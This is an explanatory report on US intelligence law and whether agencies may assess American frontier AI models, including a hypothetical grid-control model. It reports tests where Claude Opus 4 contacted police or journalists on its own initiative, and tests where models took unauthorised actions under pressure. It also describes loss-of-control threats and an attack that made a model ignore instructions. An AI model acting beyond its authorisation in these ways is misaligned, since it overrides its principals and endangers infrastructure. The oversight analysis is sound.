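# US intelligence agencies and the assessment of American AI systems

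## What is the claim about US intelligence and American AI?

The United States intelligence community is a group of eighteen federal agencies and offices, officially called "elements", that gather and interpret information for the president, the military and other officials. Their main operating rules are in *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2003, 2004 and 2008. According to its preamble, the purpose of their work is to learn what foreign governments, groups and individuals, and their agents, are doing, can do and intend to do.

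Five offices matter most for AI:

- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the community, advises the president, sets priorities and can assign analytic tasks to the elements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) collects only openly or from public sources.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects and analyses foreign intelligence, often clandestinely, and carries out covert action. It may not take on internal security work inside the United States.
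- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and other signals. Its director also has a security role for the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects foreign intelligence and counters foreign spies inside the country, under the Attorney General. It is also a law enforcement agency.
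- The Office of Intelligence and Analysis at the Department of Homeland Security works from open and public sources, for its own department and for national needs.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, come mainly from private companies, many of them American. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the US share of the world's computing power at 74.4 percent, and the private sector's share of that at almost 94 percent. US intelligence agencies focus on foreign countries, but much of the technology is held by American companies, and the law limits what the agencies may gather about them.

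### The chain of reasoning

From this some people infer that the dangers of American AI fall outside intelligence analysis altogether. Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

1. Intelligence agencies study foreign threats.
2. American AI developers are "US persons", a legal category that takes in citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States. Intelligence agencies may collect information about US persons only under special rules.
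3. Intelligence analysts therefore do not assess the risks of American models.
4. Official threat reports, as a result, describe AI mainly as something that rivals have.

No one seems to have published this argument in full. It is best treated as an inference from the law, mainly Executive Order 12333, and the law gives it some support. For example, elements of the intelligence community other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

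The "therefore" in the claim is weak because a limit on gathering information about a company does not ban agencies from assessing what it makes. The point about threat reports is also shaky. In its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), ODNI named China as the most capable competitor in AI, but it also wrote that humans must keep control of the machines. The defence news site Defense One (2026) observed that the 2026 edition gave AI far more prominence than the previous two, and treated it more as a theme running through other threats than as a separate actor or capability.

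Several authors come close to parts of the claim. Rosen and Covino come closest in *After Mythos*, a policy memo written after the developer Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model was too capable at hacking for public release. They would have ODNI track adversaries' computing infrastructure, models and talent. For risk reports from industry and evaluations by outside testers, they prefer the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models under voluntary agreements. This division of labour resembles the claim, but they base it on which agency is better placed to do the work, not on what the law forbids. They also want ODNI to become the federal "fusion point" for AI risk information, working with CAISI and combining both kinds of information, which implies that they do not consider American models off limits to intelligence analysts.

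A rival explanation for any gap in the government's knowledge is that companies don't have to tell it much. Egan and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the government by default cannot see frontier development and relies largely on what developers choose to share. They cite a report that one frontier developer received legal advice not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a similar complaint about models that companies use internally for months before outsiders learn they exist. In its hypothetical example, a company's foreign employees could freely use "Mythos 5.5", a model more capable than one already under export controls, while officials knew little about it.

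The two explanations call for different remedies. If the foreign mandate is the obstacle, Congress or the president would have to change the rules of intelligence work. If access is the obstacle, a contract or a disclosure law could fix it, and the information could go to any agency inside or outside the intelligence community.

Events in 2026 also fit badly with the idea that American models are beyond the agencies' reach. In May, Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported, citing several unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had been testing Mythos. It also relayed a Washington Post report that the Trump administration was split over whether the spy agencies or the Commerce Department should have first claim on evaluating models, with Commerce officials resisting a White House proposal to put an evaluation centre inside the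 intelligence community. Executive Order 14409, issued later in the year, gives the NSA a role in testing American models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* described the order as a significant shift in the federal approach.

### Four activities that the claim runs together

"Assessing American AI" can mean gathering information about a developer, analysing information the government already holds, testing a model, or making the developer do something. An agency may be allowed to do one of these but not another.

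The rules on US persons are strictest for collection. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that Executive Order 12333 does not define "collected", but the agencies' own procedures generally count information as collected once an agency component receives it. Data that only passes through a system, or that an officer views without saving or using, does not count. Intercepting a developer's internal messages would clearly be collection and would need a legal basis. Downloading the safety report that the developer publishes with a new model is also collection, but the order requires the agencies' procedures to permit the collection of public information and of anything the company consents to hand over.

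Analysis does not require any new intrusion on anyone. An analyst might use published safety reports, test results from another agency, and intercepted messages in which foreign hackers discuss an American model to judge what the model adds to the hackers' abilities. The order still governs how intelligence elements retain and share information concerning US persons, but those rules do not stop the analyst from drawing a conclusion.

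To test a model, evaluators give it questions or tasks, record what it does, and may try to defeat its safeguards. They need access to the model, which an agency can buy or obtain by agreement. One legal worry was that an agency acquiring a commercial model would "collect" all the personal data in its training text. Feldman writes that ODNI's interim guidance of November 2024 sensibly avoided that result. But under the guidance, the ordinary rules apply again when an agency trains a model further on data they cover, such as information about Americans. On that reading, testing a purchased model only with prompts raises no problem about the training data, though retraining it first on an agency's files might. Feldman writes about agencies adopting models for their own work, so his article removes one objection to testing but does not settle who should test for danger.

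An agency can test a model closely in order to use it and still give no one else a judgement about the harm it could do. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was talking about the NSA having "the most capable hacking tools" when he told a conference in May that it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access, Defense One reported.

Executive Order 12333 directs the internal management of the executive branch and gives no power to make a private developer open a model to inspection, delay a release or switch a system off. Other parts of government do have powers that can change what a developer does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that the company then shut off access for everyone. The Commerce Department is not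 on the order's list of intelligence elements, though an intelligence agency might supply the warning that leads to such controls.

### Four hazards, and which of them are foreign

The claim also groups "the risks" of American models together, but under intelligence law it matters whether a risk has a foreign nexus, meaning a link to a foreign power, organisation or person that brings the risk within foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

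Theft of an AI model by a foreign state clearly has a foreign nexus. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without its maker. Counterintelligence exists mainly to stop espionage on behalf of foreign powers, and the agencies can act when the victim is an American company. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials urged the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 to have the agencies devote more resources to protecting AI companies. In testimony that April, Lohn (2026) described many of the developers as relative upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated spying. Distillation, in which one developer trains its model on another model's answers, is similar to theft. In February, Axios reported, Anthropic accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, MiniMax and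 Moonshot of doing this through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with its Claude models. The accused are companies rather than governments, but the involvement of a foreign organisation is enough for a foreign nexus.

Misuse by foreign actors also has a foreign nexus, and it poses the biggest problem for the claim. If a ransomware gang abroad gets hold of an American model that finds software flaws, nobody can estimate the threat from the gang without knowing how well the model finds them. The model's abilities matter even before anyone abroad has used it. Egan and colleagues argue that once a frontier model shows a capability, the same capability reliably appears soon afterwards in foreign, cheaper or openly downloadable models. Rosen and Covino put China's AI sector about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If they are right, a test of an American model this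 year is a fair forecast of what a foreign service will have next year, so even an analyst who sticks strictly to foreign threats has a good reason to want the results.

Misuse by Americans normally has no foreign connection. A citizen who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud or break into a former employer's network is a matter for the police and the FBI's criminal investigators, whose work the executive order expressly leaves alone. But ODNI's 2026 assessment discusses at some length attackers who live in the United States and are inspired by terrorist groups abroad, including the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. If such a person turned to an American model for help, the case would become intelligence work because of the tie to the foreign group, not because of the model's American origin.

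The hardest case is a model that acts against its developer's instructions, or in ways that nobody authorised, since there may be no adversary involved. Egan and colleagues describe a mild example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. When prompts encouraged initiative and the scenario involved serious misconduct by a user, the model often tried to contact outsiders such as the police or journalists. Other companies' models sometimes did much the same. Under the executive order's definition, counterintelligence is directed at espionage, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons, or by international terrorists, and a model that goes wrong by itself is not acting for any of them.

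Some authors nonetheless regard this as a national security matter. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argued that the US government should be formally responsible for evaluating two kinds of threat: hostile people and governments using the most advanced models, and loss of control over a highly capable model whose aims have diverged from its makers'. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the federal government's ability to detect AI-related threats, includes loss of control among its three scenarios. Both papers argue that some part of the government should watch for loss of control, though neither treats it as a foreign threat. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* pointed to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, as a body that had begun this work.

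Intelligence agencies have one stake in this hazard that does not depend on a foreign connection, because they use these models themselves and need to keep their own work secure. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, published an analysis of tests in which models given access, a goal and some pressure sometimes did things the institution would not have authorised. According to the article, an agency that lets such a system handle secret material has to check whether it is doing the job the agency believes it is doing.

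The hazards can also be hard to tell apart at the start. The first sign of an intrusion into a company's network may look the same whether a foreign intelligence service, an American criminal or a runaway AI agent is behind it, so investigators may have to look for a foreign connection before they can rule one out.

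## What do the statutes and Executive Order 12333 permit?

The limits on American intelligence agencies go back to Operation CHAOS, a CIA search for foreign connections that went too far. The agency set it up in 1967 because President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The CIA saw little sign of foreign direction and told the White House so, but the only way to prove that no link existed was to examine more Americans. By the time it ended the operation in 1974, it had files on about 7,200 Americans and a computer index of some 300,000 people and organisations.

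The NSA ran two programmes of its own. Under SHAMROCK, which its Army predecessor began in 1945, three telegraph companies handed over copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. Under MINARET, between 1967 and 1973, analysts searched intercepted international messages for the names of more than a thousand Americans whom the FBI, the CIA and other agencies had put on watch lists. The lists included Martin Luther King and, as the NSA's declassified history later revealed, Senator Frank Church of Idaho.

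The New York Times disclosed much of the CIA's domestic work in December 1974. The next month the Senate created a select committee chaired by Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee spent more than a year documenting these programmes and the FBI's campaigns against domestic political groups. The CIA had broken a 1947 law in which Congress barred it from police work and internal security, partly because members feared a secret police. The NSA had no comparable bar because President Truman had created it by a secret memorandum in 1952.

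This period produced two kinds of rules, the first of which concerned wiretaps. In 1972 the Supreme Court had held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap a domestic organisation, even for national security, but it left open what the president may do about foreign powers and their agents. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires a special court to approve electronic surveillance inside the country for intelligence purposes. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and can't treat an American as such an agent because of speech or protest alone.

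Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan dealt with most of the rest by executive order, in 1976, 1978 and 1981. Congress worked on a full statutory charter for the agencies in the late 1970s but never passed one. Most of the rules on US persons are therefore still in Reagan's order, Executive Order 12333, which any president can amend without a vote in Congress.

### What changed after September 11

CIA officers had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future 9/11 hijackers, held an American visa, but the FBI did not start looking for him until late August 2001. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the foreign agencies watched for threats overseas while the domestic agencies waited for evidence of a threat from inside the country, so nobody was looking for a foreign threat to targets at home.

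Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence, put the National Counterterrorism Center into statute and rewrote the definition of "national intelligence". The old definition covered intelligence of interest to more than one department and largely left out the FBI's counterintelligence and law enforcement work. The new one dropped that exclusion and added a list of subjects that ends with homeland security. President Bush amended Executive Order 12333 to match in 2008.

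The reform expanded what the head of the intelligence community may see and coordinate, but it gave the agencies no general permission to collect intelligence on Americans. It also left unchanged FISA's probable cause test and the ban on internal security work by the CIA.

### The definitions in the statute

The current definitions are in section 3 of the *National Security Act of 1947*, which is also 50 U.S.C. 3003. They build on one another:

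- Intelligence "includes foreign intelligence and counterintelligence".
- Foreign intelligence means information about what foreign governments, organisations or persons can do, intend to do or are doing, or about international terrorist activities.
- Counterintelligence has much the same meaning as in the executive order, and depends on the same foreign actors or on international terrorism.
- National intelligence refers to all intelligence, "regardless of the source from which derived", that pertains to more than one federal agency and involves at least one of three subjects. These are threats to the United States, its people, property or interests; weapons of mass destruction; and "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland security". The information may come from inside or outside the country.

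The first definition is older than the 2004 reform. Justia's *Definitions* (1997) has the same wording and shows that Congress added the section in 1992. The official United States Code's *Definitions* (2023) repeats it. An intelligence bill that reached the Senate calendar in May 2026 quotes the key words to replace them, so they were still law then.

A separate section, 50 U.S.C. 3036, restricts the CIA. It allows the CIA director to collect intelligence through human sources and other appropriate means, but denies the director police, subpoena and law enforcement powers and any internal security functions. The CIA therefore cannot arrest anyone, order a company to produce documents, or take charge of protecting the country from threats by its own residents. The section does not forbid the CIA to work inside the United States or to hold information about Americans. The CIA does both, for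 instance when business travellers volunteer to describe what they saw abroad. The section also gives the director the job of analysis, which it describes as correlating and evaluating intelligence related to national security.

The act also prohibits collecting or keeping information about US persons on the basis of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and assembly. It requires annual reports on the intelligence community's domestic activities, which suggests that the law allows some.

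### Missions under the executive order

Under Executive Order 12333, an intelligence element needs both a mission that covers the subject and procedures that let it handle any information about Americans the work brings in.

Part 1 assigns the missions in wording that differs between elements. In the White House text of 2008, the CIA and the FBI's intelligence elements collect and analyse "foreign intelligence and counterintelligence", and the NSA handles signals intelligence for the same two purposes. The order uses a broader phrase, "information, intelligence, and counterintelligence", for ODNI and for the intelligence offices at Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and the Drug Enforcement Administration. It seems to make a trade, allowing broader subject matter to the offices that collect only in the open than to those that spy.

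The heads of all departments, including those outside the intelligence community, must give the DNI access to information relevant to national security, unless the law or the president excludes it. The DNI may also send "advisory tasking" to departments outside the community, such as the Commerce Department, asking them to collect or analyse information. They must respond as far as possible under their own policies.

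### Collecting information about Americans

Under Executive Order 12333, a company is a US person if it is incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. A Delaware subsidiary of a private Japanese firm therefore qualifies. If five Americans incorporate a company in London, they are still protected as individuals, but the company is not a US person.

Section 2.3 allows elements to collect, retain or disseminate information about US persons only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. Those procedures must permit ten types of information. The first is public or volunteered information, and the second is foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which expressly includes information about corporations. Others include information from lawful counterintelligence or terrorism investigations, information needed to protect people's safety, and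 incidentally obtained information that may point to a crime. The safety category mentions victims of international terrorists as an example, but it covers "any persons or organizations" and does not specify the source of the danger.

The ban on looking into Americans' domestic activities is narrow and belongs to the foreign intelligence category. When foreign intelligence can be obtained only inside the United States, the FBI normally collects it. Other authorised elements may do so when the intelligence is significant, provided that they do not act "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons". An NSA officer who targets a foreign hacker and incidentally learns something about an American company has not broken the ban. The officer would break it by naming the hacker as the target in order to learn about the company.

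The order is stricter about methods. Intelligence agencies must use the least intrusive techniques feasible inside the United States or against Americans abroad. The CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance in the country except for training, testing or countering hostile surveillance. Only the FBI may conduct physical searches there without consent, with narrow exceptions for military counterintelligence and for foreigners' belongings that the CIA already lawfully holds. For any technique that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause to believe that it is directed against a foreign power or its agent. An intelligence officer may not secretly join an American organisation unless approved procedures allow it and the purpose is lawful and essential.

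Other provisions allow elements of the intelligence community to sign contracts with private American companies and, unless another law forbids it, to help law enforcement and other civil authorities. Elements can also provide specialised equipment, technical knowledge or expert staff to any federal department, though the element's general counsel must approve each loan of staff. An intelligence agency's specialists can therefore work on another department's problem without the agency claiming it as its own mission.

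### The Attorney General's procedures

The order is too general for officers to apply in their daily work, so each element has its own procedures. The element's head or department issues them, and the Attorney General approves them after consulting the DNI. The Attorney General must give reasons for refusing to approve the procedures of any element other than the FBI. Disputes that are not about the law go to the National Security Council. The congressional intelligence committees must have access to new procedures.

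A Defense Department manual from August 2016 covers the NSA and the other military intelligence agencies. The CIA's guidelines date from January 2017, ODNI's from late 2020, and the FBI's guidelines for domestic operations from 2008. The rules differ by agency. For example, the Homeland Security office's 2017 guidelines include domestic terrorism and threats to critical infrastructure among its missions, subjects the CIA could not take up without a foreign link.

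Suppose the NSA intercepts a call in which a foreign official talks about bribing an American executive. The official is a proper foreign intelligence target, and the agency has picked up the executive's name incidentally. Under the Defense Department manual, the agency must then decide whether it may keep the information permanently, often within five years, or longer if the target was abroad. If the information qualifies as foreign intelligence, the agency can keep it and write a report. The report will normally say "a US person" in place of the name, and a reader who needs the name must ask for it, a step called unmasking.

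None of these steps limits what an analyst may conclude about the bribe. But the procedures can weaken analysis indirectly, because an analyst cannot later use information they were not allowed to keep.

### Does national intelligence need a foreign link?

The hardest question in the statute is whether "national intelligence" covers purely domestic threats. For example, if an American with no foreign ties started growing a dangerous pathogen in his garage, several agencies would want to know about him, but the definition can be read either to cover that threat or to exclude it.

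On the wide reading, information about him is national intelligence because he threatens the country's people, his case involves a weapon of mass destruction, and the definition does not require the threat to come from abroad. The U.S. Congress wrote that foreign intelligence "means" certain things but that intelligence "includes" two things, and lawyers usually take "includes" to introduce examples rather than a complete list. The statute also uses "intelligence" for purely domestic subjects. Its description of the National Counterterrorism Center's main task excludes intelligence that pertains exclusively to domestic terrorists, an exception that would be unnecessary if all intelligence were foreign. The act's provision for a Climate Security Advisory Council is weaker evidence because, although no hostile power directs the climate, many of the security effects of climate change occur in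 other countries.

On the narrow reading, information must already be intelligence before any other test applies, because the statute defines national intelligence as "all intelligence" that passes certain tests. The statute names two kinds of intelligence, and both require a foreign actor or international terrorism. The phrase about information gathered inside the United States describes where information comes from and does not settle whom it must concern. A hotel bill from Ohio, for example, can expose a foreign spy. If "includes" means that other kinds of information can also count as intelligence, the definition has almost no limit. Burglary statistics would become national intelligence once two agencies wanted them and someone could connect them to homeland security.

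Executive Order 12333 repeats the statute's definition in nearly the same words, so the definition cannot settle the matter, and the order's other provisions support both readings. The order describes the intelligence effort as protecting national interests from "foreign security threats", which favours the narrow reading. A few lines later, it calls for special emphasis on espionage, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction but describes only espionage as foreign, which favours the broader reading.

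The wide reading fits the words of the statute better, chiefly because of the contrast between "means" and "includes" and the exception for domestic terrorists. The narrow reading fits the history better, since it would be odd for a Congress that remembered CHAOS to open purely domestic matters to the spy agencies through a definition, without saying so directly. The courts may never decide between the two, because the order says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The agencies' own lawyers will therefore mostly decide the question.

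Whether the man in the garage counts as a matter of national intelligence makes less difference than the arguments suggest, because a definition does not authorize anyone to collect information. If he does count, the DNI has a stronger claim to see what the FBI knows about him and to have analysts assess the danger. But the CIA still has no internal security role, and FISA gives no authority to wiretap an American who is not working for a foreign power. If he does not count, the FBI can still investigate him as a criminal and borrow experts from the intelligence agencies.

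### What S. 4615 would change

Congress normally passes an intelligence authorization act each year. The act approves spending, mostly in a classified schedule, and amends the standing law. The administration asked for $81.9 billion for the main intelligence programme for 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

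The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would adopt the narrow reading. Section 609 would replace "includes" with "means" in the definition of intelligence. It would also limit national intelligence to a single subject, "foreign threats to the United States, its people, property, or interests". Weapons of mass destruction and the catch-all on homeland security would no longer be separate subjects. The man in the garage would clearly fall outside the definition, as would an American AI model that caused harm without foreign involvement.

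Supporters of the wide reading can argue that adding the word "foreign" would be unnecessary if the text already required it. The argument is fair but not strong, because committees often amend laws to remove doubt, and courts are wary of using a later Congress's views to interpret an earlier one's words. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the committee, said that the bill would "return our intelligence agencies back to their core mission", JNS reported in *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. His remark could mean that the law had moved away from that mission, or only that the agencies had.

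Section 602 would set statutory rules for unmasking, the disclosure of US-person names hidden in intelligence reports. Anyone who wanted a hidden name would have to apply in writing, list everyone who would see it and give a factual reason why each of them needed it. Only the head of the element that issued the report, or specifically authorised staff, could approve the request. If another element had supplied the name, that element would also have to agree. Elements would keep the records for at least ten years and report their totals to Congress annually. In an emergency, an element could disclose the name first and complete the paperwork promptly afterwards. Extra checks would apply to members of a presidential transition team and to holders of federal office. The section would also cover the names of American companies, because it takes its definition of a US person from FISA and the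 executive order. It would add to the existing procedures without replacing them.

Section 603 would do the same for analytic standards, which the DNI now sets largely by directive. Reports that combine several types of intelligence would have to be objective, timely and free of political influence. They would also have to draw on all relevant information available, explain their uncertainties and consider alternative explanations. Most would need a section on how the analysts had met the standards, but very short reports and items for the president's daily briefing would not. To meet the relevance standard, reports would have to offer insight into "United States national security issues", a phrase that does not include the word "foreign". Section 603 alone would therefore not confine analysts to foreign subjects, however section 609 changed the definitions.

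The NSA would gain a clearer analytic role. The executive order has the agency analyse signals intelligence, but section 501 would let its director correlate and evaluate "intelligence related to national security" from any source and send the results to Congress and executive agencies. This resembles the CIA's statutory job. Section 609 would limit the new power by redefining two phrases, including this one, around foreign threats. Section 507 would have the NSA director provide overall direction for signals intelligence across the intelligence community, much as the order already does.

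The Homeland Security intelligence office would change the most. Section 506 would shift the focus of much of its work from terrorism to "foreign threats". This would expand the office's role in foreign matters and remove most of its role in purely domestic ones, though the Secretary would decide which information pertains to a foreign threat. The office could no longer collect information "targeting any United States person", a term that again includes most American companies. On its face, this ban has no exception for public information or consent, though the executive order permits collection in both cases. The office would still have to share information with companies and with state and local governments, and could presumably receive what they chose to send.

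Other sections of the bill follow the same pattern. Section 308 would deny the DNI police, subpoena and law enforcement powers and internal security functions, in the same terms that now apply to the CIA. Section 305 would let the National Counterterrorism Center receive and keep intelligence on domestic terrorism only to support its work on international terrorism. Section 606, however, would bring the intelligence community closer to the Commerce Department by placing a counterintelligence office there, run by an intelligence officer. The office would pass threat information to the department and set up ways for the department's experts, including those without security clearances, to share what they know with the intelligence agencies.

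Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, voted against the bill in committee. In a statement carried in Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026), he called the Commerce office an unnecessary expansion of the intelligence community. He also objected that the counterterrorism centre was moving into domestic law enforcement just as the bill would end Senate confirmation of its director. The bill would also end confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and ODNI, who are among the officials most likely to resolve the dispute over definitions.

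None of this is law. Cotton reported the bill to the Senate on 20 May 2026, and the next day the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that it had approved the bill by 14 votes to 3. The latest action listed in *US SB4615* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, is the filing of the committee's written report on 5 August, with additional and minority views. Last year's intelligence act became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorization act, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. This year's bill could take the same route, but the defence bill is contested. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after Senate Democrats had blocked debate in their chamber.

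## Could an analyst lawfully assess an American model?

Suppose that Larkspur AI, an invented company, is about to release a model that can operate other software unattended for days. Its American founders incorporated it in Delaware, so it is a US person. Several power companies plan to let the model maintain their control systems. A White House official asks the intelligence agencies whether the model might act outside its instructions and damage the grid. Nobody suspects that a foreign power or a hacker is involved.

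An analyst needs a mission that covers the question before she can use any source, and the agencies' missions differ. The CIA and the NSA work on foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and so far the question involves nothing foreign. The intelligence office at the Department of Homeland Security is better placed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security Intelligence Enterprise* says the department's intelligence staff support threat warning and the protection of critical infrastructure, among other activities. The office's own rules, the *Office of Intelligence and Analysis Intelligence Oversight Program and Guidelines* (2017), also make threats to critical infrastructure part of its work. A faulty model could reasonably count as such a threat, though the drafters were probably thinking of attackers. ODNI could take the question too, more easily if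 its lawyers read "national intelligence" broadly. Suppose, then, that the analyst works at Homeland Security and asks other agencies for anything useful they hold.

### The published safety report

Larkspur publishes a safety report that describes how the model behaved in tests. The analyst may download it, keep it and quote it, because section 2.3 of Executive Order 12333 requires every intelligence element's procedures to permit the collection of public information about US persons. An analyst at the CIA, the NSA or ODNI could do the same if the subject fell within her agency's mission. The provision also covers research papers, court filings and complaints that customers post online.

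Intelligence managers have been encouraging this kind of work. Federal News Network reported in 2024 that a new ODNI strategy aimed to make open-source intelligence a "first resort" for collectors and analysts, and that new standards showed them how to cite it.

The analyst's report can name Larkspur. Agencies hide names mainly when the information is not public, and a report on the company's own website is public. *Central Intelligence Agency Implementation of Intelligence Community Policy Guidance 107.1*, for example, deals with requests for nonpublic information that identifies a "known, unconsenting U.S. person".

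The analyst does have to be careful about her purpose. She may read what Larkspur's chief executive has written about the model's faults, but under the National Security Act she could not keep a file on him just because he campaigns against AI regulation. She should also remember that Larkspur chose the tests and decided which results to publish.

### Access that the company grants

To learn more, the government can ask Larkspur for access to the model before its release, perhaps with the safeguards switched off. Section 2.3 treats consent the same way as public information, so again every element can use it. The NSA's rules come from the Defense Department manual, which allows consent to be oral or written. NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reprints the manual's rules with the agency's name in place of general terms. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta,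 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in a voluntary testing programme, although its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

Larkspur can consent only for itself. Its engineers could run a simulated power grid in front of the analyst, or give her their unpublished results. But logs of customers' conversations with the model are information about the customers, many of them Americans who never agreed to share anything with an intelligence agency.

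It is also unclear how free a developer is to refuse. According to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to let the government vet the partners who would receive its GPT-5.6 model, two weeks after Washington forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. Consent given under such pressure probably still counts as consent under section 2.3, but a company might attach conditions, such as a limit on who sees the results.

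Larkspur has consented, so the CIA's procedure for masked names would not apply to it, and a report could name the company unless the two sides had agreed otherwise. Technical details have separate protection under the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

### Data from a broker

A data broker might sell location records from the phones of Larkspur's engineers, or logs of internet traffic between Larkspur's servers and a power company's. The Defense Department manual defines publicly available information to include information that the public can buy, and other elements have broadly similar definitions. Such data therefore normally falls under the same provision as the safety report, and any element with a suitable mission can buy it. Since 2024 the agencies have also had a shared policy framework for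 commercially available information, which adds safeguards for sensitive data.

Critics think this gives the agencies too much freedom. Patel (2026) warned in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

The analyst would still have trouble justifying the phone records. The executive order requires agencies to use the least intrusive techniques feasible inside the United States, and the engineers' movements reveal little about how a model behaves. The traffic logs are easier to defend, especially if a power company had already noticed unexplained connections from Larkspur's servers. In a report based on those logs, the analyst would normally leave out individual engineers' names. She would name Larkspur only if readers needed to know which company it was, as they probably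 would here.

### The company's private messages

Larkspur's engineers discuss the model's faults in an internal chat channel, and the analyst might learn more from it than from any other source. No intelligence agency may intercept the channel for this purpose. The limits on Homeland Security's office and the CIA prohibit them from doing so, and neither the NSA nor the FBI could get a FISA order, because nothing suggests that Larkspur is a foreign power or an agent of one.

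Section 2.3 also has a category for information needed to protect people's safety. The messages might well fall into it, since a grid failure can kill people. But the category only describes a type of information that agencies may collect and keep, and does not authorise a wiretap to get it.

The FBI could also obtain the messages through a criminal investigation, if a judge issued a warrant based on probable cause to believe that they contained evidence of a crime. The analyst still might not see all of them, because federal wiretap law lets investigators share the contents of intercepted communications with intelligence officials mainly when they include foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A conversation about a purely domestic fault would include neither.

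Larkspur could also hand over the messages voluntarily, in which case the rules on consent would apply to its name. If an intelligence agency lawfully received the messages without Larkspur's consent, it would normally mask the company's name unless readers needed it to understand the report.

### Foreign communications about the company

Now suppose the NSA intercepts a call between two officers in a foreign military hacking unit. They discuss an experiment in which they got Larkspur's model to ignore its instructions and shut down a simulated substation. The NSA may collect the call because it is really targeting the officers, not Larkspur. It may keep what they said about Larkspur as foreign intelligence, another type of information that section 2.3 permits. Because the question now has a foreign connection, CIA analysts can work on it too.

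An analyst may also want to search for the company's name in calls the NSA has already collected. The Defense Department manual restricts such searches when nobody has yet evaluated the information about Americans in the data. Each query must be relevant to the mission, narrowly tailored and supported by a written justification, as Feldman explains.

Whether a report named Larkspur would depend partly on which agency wrote it. *Protecting U.S. Person Identities in FISA Disseminations*, an official summary of the rules for FISA material, explains that the NSA often masks an American identity even when its procedures would allow the name. A senior official decides whether to release a masked name. ODNI's *Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports* guides all elements of the intelligence community in handling requests for such names.

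CIA practice has been different. *Problems with the IC's Preemptive 702 Unmasking Reports* (2017), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, quotes an official review which found that the agency rarely masked names in the reports reviewed. Those reports went to a few recipients, very often in reply to a question about a particular person or threat, and the readers needed the name to understand the answer.

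The statistics on unmasking include companies as well as people. An ODNI official told ABC News that the 2018 count included each release of a name, so one corporation could appear several times. He added that a few of the reports contained the masked identities of many victims of malicious cyber activity.

If the company's name were masked, a warning that "a US company's model" can shut down a substation would be of little use to a power company trying to decide which model to disconnect. The analyst would therefore have good grounds for requesting the name.

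### The guidance on foundation models

If Larkspur grants special access, government lawyers will also consult the *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models*, which the Intelligence Community (2024) adopted to fit the Attorney General's procedures to a new technology. A foundation model is an AI system that is trained on broad data and has many uses. *SI Ethics*, an official index of the community's AI policies, still lists the guidance, but with "Foundation SI Models" (SI for Super Intelligence) in the title.

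The guidance governs the agencies' own use of models. It does not explain how to judge whether a model is dangerous, and it neither assigns any agency that job nor prohibits it. It is relevant to the Larkspur example only because testing a model involves using it.

Under the guidance, an agency "acquires" a model when it hosts the model on a government or contractor's server, or gets access through a website or programming interface on terms unavailable to the general public. Early access to Larkspur's unreleased model would qualify, but an ordinary customer account would not. Acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data, but it could if the agency had the ability, authority and intention to recover the data in its original form.

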